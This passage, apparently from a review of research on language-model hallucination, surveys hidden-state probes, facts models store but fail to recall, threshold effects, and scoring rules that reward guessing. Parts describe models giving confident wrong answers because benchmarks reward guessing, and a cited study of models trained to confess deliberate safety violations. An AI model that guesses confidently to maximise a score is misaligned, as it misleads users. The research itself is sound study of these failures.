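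The division also predicts which errors developers can fix. Kim and colleagues tested existing methods for reducing hallucination that had been given only the original questions. Among the errors they flagged, methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30% of semantic illusions but only 2% to 4% of confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. This agrees with the contrast Simhi and colleagues found, though the two groups drew the line between knowledge and ignorance in very different places.

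When models were invited to say "I don't know", nearly all of the errors that had counted as confabulations moved to the group with expressed uncertainty. So even when a model could not produce the right answer, it could usually indicate that it did not know, at least once in many attempts, though it almost never did so without the invitation.

### Stored facts that larger models fail to recall

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, which have not learned many facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using a method that did not need access to hidden states. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared and had it supply the answer, either by completing the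 sentence or by answering a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in both directions. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 26–34% of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 had stored more than 70% of the facts that this test counted as unknown to it. This evidence suggests that larger models still answer some questions wrong when they have stored the answer, and that these cases make up a larger share of their errors because they have fewer facts missing.

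The definitions account for some of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly more than half the time. The passages averaged 116 words and may sometimes have let a model work out an answer it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

The pattern of failures is harder to explain away. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Most models were also worse at recalling facts in the reverse direction, but this gap disappeared when they could choose from a list of options, so they could recognise names they had failed to produce. Rewording the questions made no significant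 difference on average. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, since a new wording can correct one answer and make another wrong.

Calderon and colleagues compare these failures to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Models designed for reasoning used it to recover between 40% and 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, even though the questions required no chain of inference. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to reach some seemingly hidden knowledge only in the right context. If so, Gemma might have answered "Volvo Buses" if the prompt had more closely resembled the text that taught it about the B58.

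## The view that probes read recall and difficulty, not truth

A probe can predict a model's wrong answers without using any information about the answers themselves. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than famous ones, and on long calculations than short ones, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names or hard questions will flag many errors. Sceptics think most successful probes work largely this way. If they are right, a model's hidden states can differ between true and false answers without representing the false ones as false.

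### Properties that usually go with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) made an early case for this view in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters, and at first got similarly good results on topics missing from the training data. Then they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In the table, each range covers three late layers. For the last column, the training data also included the plain versions of the test statements and some negated statements about the other topic.

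| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would judge each negated fact as if it were the plain one and get only about 18% right. The actual results for facts were closer to 18% than to the 82% expected from a probe that detected truth. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some other feature, which correlates with truth in plain statements but not in slightly different ones. Contrast-consistent search did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57% on pairs of plain and negated statements. At two of the three layers, it had mostly learned which sentence contained the negation.

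Bao and colleagues found that newer models often pass the negation test, but the wider argument does not depend on negation. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label confidently. Such statements also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online, so a probe could be detecting one of those properties instead of truth. More varied data can rule out some of these alternatives, but not all, because researchers cannot confidently label the contested statements that would separate truth from common belief.

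Levinstein and Herrmann add that even an accurate probe may not show what a model believes. They imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about whether stocks will rise. The investor can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, a probe can use information in the hidden states to make accurate judgments that the model itself never makes. Levinstein and Herrmann think models may still have beliefs, since tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that only better experiments can settle whether models do so.

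Role-play can separate truth from what a speaker would believe, because a model can play a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers they collected from three models playing such characters. Many of the probes failed, particularly at telling right answers from wrong ones under the same persona prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona.

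Another property that may accompany truth is familiar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements without changing what they claimed, for instance by adding typing errors, translating them into French or putting the words in the order that Yoda uses in *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance could not come from a probe's failure to transfer. They measured how unfamiliar the text was to the model by its perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

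perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log p(token *i*))

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, but did worse on altered statements as the average perplexity of those statements rose. Haller and colleagues found the same decline in all four model families they tested, and it persisted on exam questions that the model had answered correctly. P(True) declined even faster than the probes.

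These results show that the separation between true and false statements depends on familiar wording, but not that the probes detect familiarity. Typing errors and machine translation can obscure what a statement claims, and a genuine truth signal would also weaken if the model could not extract that claim.

### Errors with and without a stored association

Cheang and colleagues make the most detailed case that probes read recall. They had the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name.

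To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name, so that later tokens could not draw on its hidden states. They compared the model's output probabilities with and without the block using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

*P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average. The divergence is zero if the block changes nothing. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the block lowers the probability of one from 0.9 to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is then about 0.10, out of a maximum of 0.69.

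The researchers used the average divergence among correct answers as a cut-off. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above this cut-off, and an unassociated one otherwise. An associated error relies on something the model has stored about the person, such as the link between Obama and Chicago that leads it to give Chicago as his birthplace. The paper treats "studied in Chicago" as a correct use of that link, but Obama taught there and studied elsewhere.

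Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors made up about 16% of its mistakes and 14% of Mistral's.

These shares depend heavily on the questions. For questions about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. For the people with the most page views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly three in ten errors. Well-known people probably come up more often in users' questions than in this dataset, so associated errors would make up a larger share of the errors users see.

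The shares also depend on the cut-off, since a lower one would move some errors from the unassociated group to the associated group. Some correct answers, perhaps around half, must fall below their own average, and the same rule would count them as unassociated. An "unassociated" error may therefore still draw on the name to some extent.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separated each group of errors from correct answers. They trained probes on the name's hidden states, the model's attention to the name, and the last token's hidden state. They also tried two signals that need no access to the model's internals. The table gives the AUROCs.

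| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

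For Llama, all five signals detected unassociated errors well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Page views, in the last row, are the best evidence for the sceptics because they detected Llama's unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, despite containing no information about the model or its answers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on a typical set of errors may be detecting little more than whether the model has heard of the person.

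The hidden states help explain the difference. When the model has information about a person, its middle layers carry it to the last token, and the hidden states there differ from person to person. At layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model has little information about the person, the hidden states mostly reflect the wording that the prompts share, so they resemble one another and a probe can easily pick them out.

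Some of this resemblance follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They picked out wrong answers that depended on the name about as much as correct answers do, so similar attention patterns are expected. They acknowledge this, and point out that corrupting the hidden states of the name or the last token also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

The probes also did somewhat better than chance on associated errors. Page views did not help detect these errors, so the probe's AUROC of 0.69 on Llama's last token suggests that the hidden states contain some other information about correctness. That token is the last in the prompt, before the model has written its answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked best on the answer itself, and in Gemma the evaluation behind its stated confidence seemed to form only as the answer ended. So although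 Cheang and colleagues show that a model about to make an associated error looks much like one about to be right, a check on the completed answer might still separate the two.

Most errors in this dataset are unassociated, and for these the hidden states indicate that the model has little information to base an answer on. This signal of not knowing would be the same whichever name the model then produced, and it contains neither the right answer nor any indication that the name is wrong. For associated errors, the hidden states mostly indicate successful recall, even though the model has recalled the wrong thing. The experiment does not test whether the model also holds the right answer. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may well say Honolulu under another prompt, so an associated error can also be an error despite knowledge.

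### Training a model to refuse

If a signal of not knowing is present, developers should be able to train a model to act on it. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, with each wrong answer replaced by a refusal, and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

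The last two figures are nearly the same, so the model was about as likely to refuse an associated error as a correct answer. The training had taught it to refuse when it had little stored about a person. When the researchers trained the model on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. It had apparently found few features that these errors shared and correct answers lacked.

If the same rates held across Llama's full set of answers, we estimate that after the first kind of training the model would answer about 4,800 of the 12,293 questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 29% to 51%. But it would also lose about 1,030 correct answers, and associated errors would make up 43% of its remaining mistakes, up from 16%.

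### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

If a probe detects only how hard or obscure a question is, it should not matter much which model's hidden states it reads. Kadavath and colleagues found something like this in 2022, when one model learned to predict another's successes about as well as the other model did. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, some using its own hidden states and others using another model's.

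On three sets of factual questions, a model's own hidden states had no clear advantage over another model's for predicting its errors in two of the three models. On two sets of maths problems, they had none in any model. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, with matching results on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe reading Gemma could predict Llama's errors by detecting what Gemma did not know, so the comparison could hide a real difference between the models.

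To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where a probe that detects general difficulty is little use. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states now had an advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they still had none in maths.

The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning the share of the remaining room for improvement that it closes:

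share closed = (own AUROC − other AUROC) / (1 − other AUROC)

If the other model's hidden states give an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own give 0.525, the model's own states close 0.025 of the 0.5 gap to a perfect score, or 5%. The advantage is therefore only about 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC when averaged over layers, though it was larger at the best layers. The AUROCs themselves were also low. In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model, the three original models' own probes had average AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on disputed trivia questions, as inferred from the published figures. Low scores are partly to be expected, because models are likely to disagree on questions that each of them only half knows.

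This result counts against the view that probes detect only the general difficulty of a question. If they did, a model's own hidden states should have had no advantage, but they had a consistent one. The result is weaker evidence against the view that probes read recall. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew from roughly a quarter of the way through the model, and Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects whether the model is retrieving the fact from memory. Because the probes read only the question, the experiment also cannot show whether a model recognises a particular answer as false.

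The researchers also tested how much a probe could predict from names and nouns alone. They reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by its names and noun phrases, and ran that sentence through the model. On the three factual datasets, probes on these sentences kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on full questions would still reach 0.725 if it kept 75%, without any information about what the question asked. This suggests that much of the signal before a model answers is about the subject. Names and nouns were also predictive on competition maths, probably because a word like "eigenvalue" indicates a hard problem, but they were useless on school-level maths.

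### Comparing answers to the same question

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty more directly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* illustrates the difference this makes with logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

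On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, however, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each puzzle predicted success about as well as the hidden states did, so difficulty could have explained the probe's success there. Difficulty cannot explain why, given a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from only 73 pairs, and the same comparison was inconclusive on school-level maths. Another language model, trained to predict success from the text of the reasoning, did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was in that text.

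Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, with far more data. Their results, including the Volvo case, are the hardest to explain if probes read only difficulty. A signal that the model does not recognise the B58 would be the same for "BMW" and "Volvo Buses", so it could not have ranked one above the other.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and found that probes did worse on a harder version. Some of the original false statements were ones nobody would expect a model to produce, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The researchers replaced these with false statements to which the model assigned about the same likelihood as the true ones, and left out facts that it seemed not to know. For Llama 2 7B, the best layer's average accuracy fell from 83% to 74%,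 or to 77% when they also trained the probes on the new statements. Likelihood no longer separated true from false, so the remaining accuracy is evidence that the probes detect more than plausibility.

The probes did much worse on the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and the older OPT-6.7B each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Nearly every question had both right and wrong answers, so its difficulty could not help a probe separate them. Even when trained on such answers, the probes averaged only 55% to 59% accuracy, depending on the model and layer, where guessing would give 50%.

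On similar questions, Orgad and colleagues' probe picked a right answer 78% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in reading the last token instead of the exact answer. That choice made a large difference in Orgad and colleagues' tests. The older models may also know less. The low scores therefore don't show that the models hold no information about whether an answer is true, though a sceptic can fairly say that a signal that depends this much on the choice of token is not a general measure of truth.

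### Errors in the labels

All of these comparisons depend on researchers correctly labeling the answers as right or wrong. Because there are thousands of answers, they usually use a program that compares each one with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) checked such labels against human judgments of 900 answers by three open models in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

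The human annotator found 499 of the answers free of factual errors. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of them (76%) as hallucinations when prompted to judge whether the reference supported each answer, but 76 (15%) when prompted to judge factual correctness. With the first prompt, an answer could fail because it added a true detail that the reference did not mention. Claude Opus 4.7 was less sensitive to the wording and flagged 17% of the correct answers with the first prompt and 11% with the second. Measures of word overlap between an answer and its reference, which many earlier researchers used, also agreed poorly with the human labels.

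Bad labels can distort a probe's results in either direction. Random errors make a good probe look worse than it is. But if the program that labels the answers tends to mark long ones as wrong, a probe can appear to detect falsehood when it has only learned to detect length. The problem should be smaller when the answer is a single name or date, as in the experiments of Cheang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues.

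Labels can also be wrong because of how researchers collect the answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 61% of a model's answers to school-level maths problems were marked correct when it could write at most 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the scoring program could read were correct. A probe trained to predict correctness under the shorter limit would largely have predicted whether the model would finish within it.

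### Reporting errors and reporting ignorance

Yona and colleagues argue from this kind of evidence that models have a discrimination gap, meaning they cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to eliminate errors without unacceptable drawbacks. In the studies they reviewed, confidence scores for realistic factual questions mostly had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85.

They used a simulated model, well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time, to estimate how many right answers a model would lose if it declined to answer often enough to cut its error rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.71, it would lose 52% of them, keeping only about 360 of its 750 right answers to 1,000 questions. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. The loss fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95, which is higher than they found for any method on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

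Yona and colleagues argue that more training cannot easily close this gap. They cite an experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model "cannot be aligned to report errors it cannot internally represent". They also note that truth directions transfer poorly between tasks and that models make some errors with high confidence.

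The principle is sound, but it is harder to show that a model does not represent a given error. Training can fail for other reasons, including too few examples or a reward that favors confident answers. The refusal experiment by Cheang and colleagues is better evidence, because training failed on the same errors that their probes could barely distinguish from correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues provide evidence against the view, since their probe could often rank answers correctly when the model's own output could not. Yona and colleagues themselves call the gap a conjecture. They accept that better probes might narrow it, but doubt that models represent truth across the whole range of obscure facts.

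Yona and colleagues reply that a model can avoid misleading people by reporting how uncertain it is, even if it cannot recognise its errors. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. It cannot tell which 40 are wrong, so declining to answer would withhold 60 right answers. It can instead give all 100 and say that it is unsure of each. To do this, it needs access only to its own confidence, which it computes anyway. Yona and colleagues define hallucinations as confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning does not count as one.

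A signal of not knowing is therefore enough for a model to answer "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", even if the sceptics are right about what probes detect. The models that Kim and colleagues tested sometimes gave such answers when invited to, including on questions they never got right.

This remedy works much less well for associated errors. When Llama made them, it concentrated its output probabilities on a few answers, much as it did when it was right. An honest report of its confidence would make the mistake more convincing. Yona and colleagues accept that reporting uncertainty does not help with confident errors, and that the only remedy is to give the model more knowledge.

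## The view that the knowledge is lost on the way to the answer

When a probe contradicts a model's own answer and the probe is right, lying is only one possible explanation. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues, sorts such disagreements into three kinds. It uses "deception" only for cases in which the hidden states clearly favor one answer and the model confidently gives the other. In "confabulation", the model answers confidently although the probe's result is uncertain. (Kim and colleagues later used this word for errors that no rewording corrects.) In "heterogeneity", the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's output is more accurate on others.

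In many cases, the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because more of their answers were both confident and right. In some others, combining the probe with the output gave higher accuracy than either did alone, so the output held information that the probe had missed. Neither pattern looks like a model reaching one answer internally and giving another. Both are consistent with a third reading, in which the model computes whether a statement is true and its output probabilities reflect the result, but a badly placed threshold or a tendency to guess keeps that result out of the text.

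### One number between the verdict and the answer

Villuri and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, an open model with only 600 million parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. A few had two phrases swapped instead, so they used exactly the same words as the valid conclusion.

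The model answered YES all 1,200 times, which made its accuracy exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964. The questions came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training, so the probe could not succeed by memorising forms of argument.

So far, the result resembles other reports of hidden knowledge. But Villuri and colleagues also measured the logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no probe or training. Its AUROC was 0.887, so most of the information the probe could detect had reached the model's output.

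A model can rank conclusions well and still give the same answer to all of them. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. Every valid conclusion outranks every invalid one, so the AUROC is 1. But a model that answers YES whenever the margin is above 0 will say YES to all four and be right twice. If the cut-off were 4.5 and the margins stayed the same, it would say YES to the first two and NO to the others, and get all four right.

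These four margins average 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so their average is four standard deviations above the original cut-off. Qwen's margins had a similar problem, although the valid and invalid ones overlapped. All 1,200 were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it.

If the cut-off is the main fault, moving it should fix the answers. The researchers chose a new cut-off using 29 of the logical structures, applied it to the thirtieth, and repeated this with each structure left out in turn. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked just as well and required no labeled examples, but it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. A developer would rarely know what proportion of claims are valid in ordinary use.

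Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the margins changed little. So at least in this task, the examples seem to have helped mainly by recentering the margins, not by teaching the model logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any cut-off could achieve with the original margins.

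The wording of the prompt also moved the margins. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The quality of the ranking changed much less. A model can therefore look competent at a task with one prompt and useless with another, even though it distinguishes right from wrong about equally well with both. Developers also cannot set the cut-off once and reuse it, because a cut-off from one phrasing gave between 63% and 75% accuracy on another when the two had very different average margins.

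### What changes as models grow

The next table compares three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 1,200 questions. In the second row, the model could answer only YES or NO.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, YES or NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
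| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 and then 0.008 in the larger ones. For these models and this task, a developer with access to output probabilities would gain very little from probing the model's internal states.

What remained still helped with some errors. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63%). But the probe was right on 95.0% of all the questions and the model on 93.2%, which implies that the probe got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

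The larger models hardly needed the repair. The 4B model's margins were already well placed, and a fitted cut-off did not improve its accuracy. The 8B model's free replies were less accurate because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. A misplaced threshold therefore explains the smallest model's failures well, but with a reasonable prompt it explains few of the larger models' errors.

Preference training does not seem to have caused the problem either. The base version of the smallest model already answered YES to nearly everything, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The base version of the 4B model was well centered. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the shift toward YES comes from pretraining and disappears in larger models, although an unusual prompt can bring it back.

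### Where the threshold account fits less well

Some of the signal that seemed to track validity was tracking plausibility. When the researchers removed the premises, making validity impossible to judge, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. Negated conclusions often sounded odd on their own. The premises mattered much more when the false conclusion swapped the roles of two things in an otherwise normal sentence. For those conclusions, a probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

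To remove plausibility as a cue entirely, Villuri and colleagues described an ant moving around a grid and asked whether it ended up at a given position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the answer could not be inferred from the position alone. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, neither the margin (0.538) nor the probe (0.581) did much better than guessing, which suggests that the model had not computed the ant's position.

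The results for paths of two or three moves fit the third reading less well. The margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin was less than half as far above the guessing level of 0.5. So in the cleanest of their tests where the model had computed something, much of the information was missing from the output, and moving the cut-off could not have recovered it. This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, as does the 0.6B result that supports the threshold account.

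A cut-off also cannot correct a reversed ranking. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the 4B model's margins had an AUROC as low as 0.03 with one order of the options. The model had separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but assigned them the wrong letters.

All of this evidence comes from questions with two possible answers. Hallucinations usually occur in text that a model writes itself, where there is no single margin to adjust, so the researchers also asked the models to write the conclusions. They then compared probes with ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels based on keywords, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new material and the probe 0.856. When two other language models judged the conclusions, the visible features did clearly better in the 4B model, with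 AUROCs of 0.947 to 0.970 against 0.818 to 0.837. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could recognise without access to the hidden states.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that probing freely written answers cannot establish hidden knowledge, because the text itself may explain the probe's success. This is a fair warning about long answers, but it applies less to experiments that compare one name with another, as in the Volvo case, where the wrong answer looks as complete as the right one. The threshold account has not yet been tested on those questions in the same way. The yes-or-no tasks were synthetic and in English, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not intervene on the hidden states to test whether the threshold caused the answers.

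Other comparisons also find that hidden states add little once a detector has other information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to a detector that already used the model's output raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the labels depended on whether an identifier existed in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. But on that task, knowing which identifier the answer contained already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so there was little room for improvement.

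*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with a baseline of information about the prompt, including the difficulty of its question category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise. Because the prompt features contain nothing about the model's verdict, this result supports the view that probes detect difficulty at least as much as it supports the third reading.

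### Which output to compare with

The gap between hidden states and output can vary with how researchers read the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a very large gap. They used 50 labeled multiple-choice questions to find a difference-of-means direction like Marks and Tegmark's, then scored each option in new questions by how far its hidden state lay along that direction.

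In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method chose the right answer to science questions 10 to 32 percentage points more often than the models' output probabilities did. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions about misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. The researchers concluded that the models have information about correctness that is lost during generation.

The researchers' choice of output may have exaggerated the gap. They compared the direction only with the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length. That probability is a weak baseline because it depends on the text's wording as well as its truth. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that their models were better calibrated when they could see lettered options than when they had to write an option out. Showing the model all the options and comparing the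 probabilities of their letters might therefore have revealed some of what looked like hidden knowledge.

The large gain on TruthfulQA also warrants caution. In the three smallest models, a direction fitted to science questions improved accuracy there by only 5 to 13 percentage points, while one fitted to TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 45. The 50 examples may have revealed a signal specific to misconceptions, or how the correct answers in that test tend to be worded.

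The method also did not help with freely written answers. When the researchers used it to choose among five answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between the trivia answers and the short options on which they had fitted the direction.

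### Why a model might guess

A different kind of threshold determines whether a model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have in effect set it too low by training and testing models in ways that reward guessing. The first of the two parts of their account is about what models don't know.

They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and a base model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of false output satisfies

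error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test misclassified) − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly produce, and *δ* measures one form of miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining. For a person's birthday, there is one valid date and 364 false ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test, at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or about 19.7%, of its output will be false, less whatever *δ* is. The theorem links the ability to produce true statements to the ability to recognise false ones, since a model that cannot tell them apart must sometimes generate errors.

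Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. On their account, false answers start because the model lacks the knowledge. The later stages of development can suppress its recognition that it is guessing.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 points, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining even at 1% confidence.

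A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same model expects

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and should abstain. For a confidence *p* and a penalty *λ*, answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*λ* is above zero. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, the penalty should be

*λ* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9.

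The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One admits ignorance on the other 400, and the other guesses and is right on 40 of them. Under ordinary grading, the second wins by 640 points to 600. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it loses 1,080 points for its 360 errors and scores −440, while the first still scores 600. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks that developers compete on to penalize errors in this way. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not outweigh all the other tests that reward guessing.

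They also propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one scores −*t* and abstaining scores 0. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The paper points out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that it knows its true chance of being right. A model that is 95% confident that Obama was born in Chicago would still give that false answer at this threshold.

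### Whether models follow a new scoring rule

If models guess only because the usual scoring rewards it, telling them about a different scoring rule might be enough to change their answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that when Kalai and colleagues tried their rule on four frontier models, all of them abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

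Moon tested smaller models in more detail, using 12 versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four open families. The prompts contained short factual questions and stated the rule with various thresholds. Half the conditions added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
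|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Mentioning a scoring rule made the models abstain more, and offering them the words "I abstain" had a much larger effect. The value of the rule's threshold hardly mattered. Without the offer of those words, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 even made the models slightly more willing to answer, the opposite of what the rule requires. On about 40% of the questions, one model's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. For example, it might abstain at one threshold and answer at a higher one.

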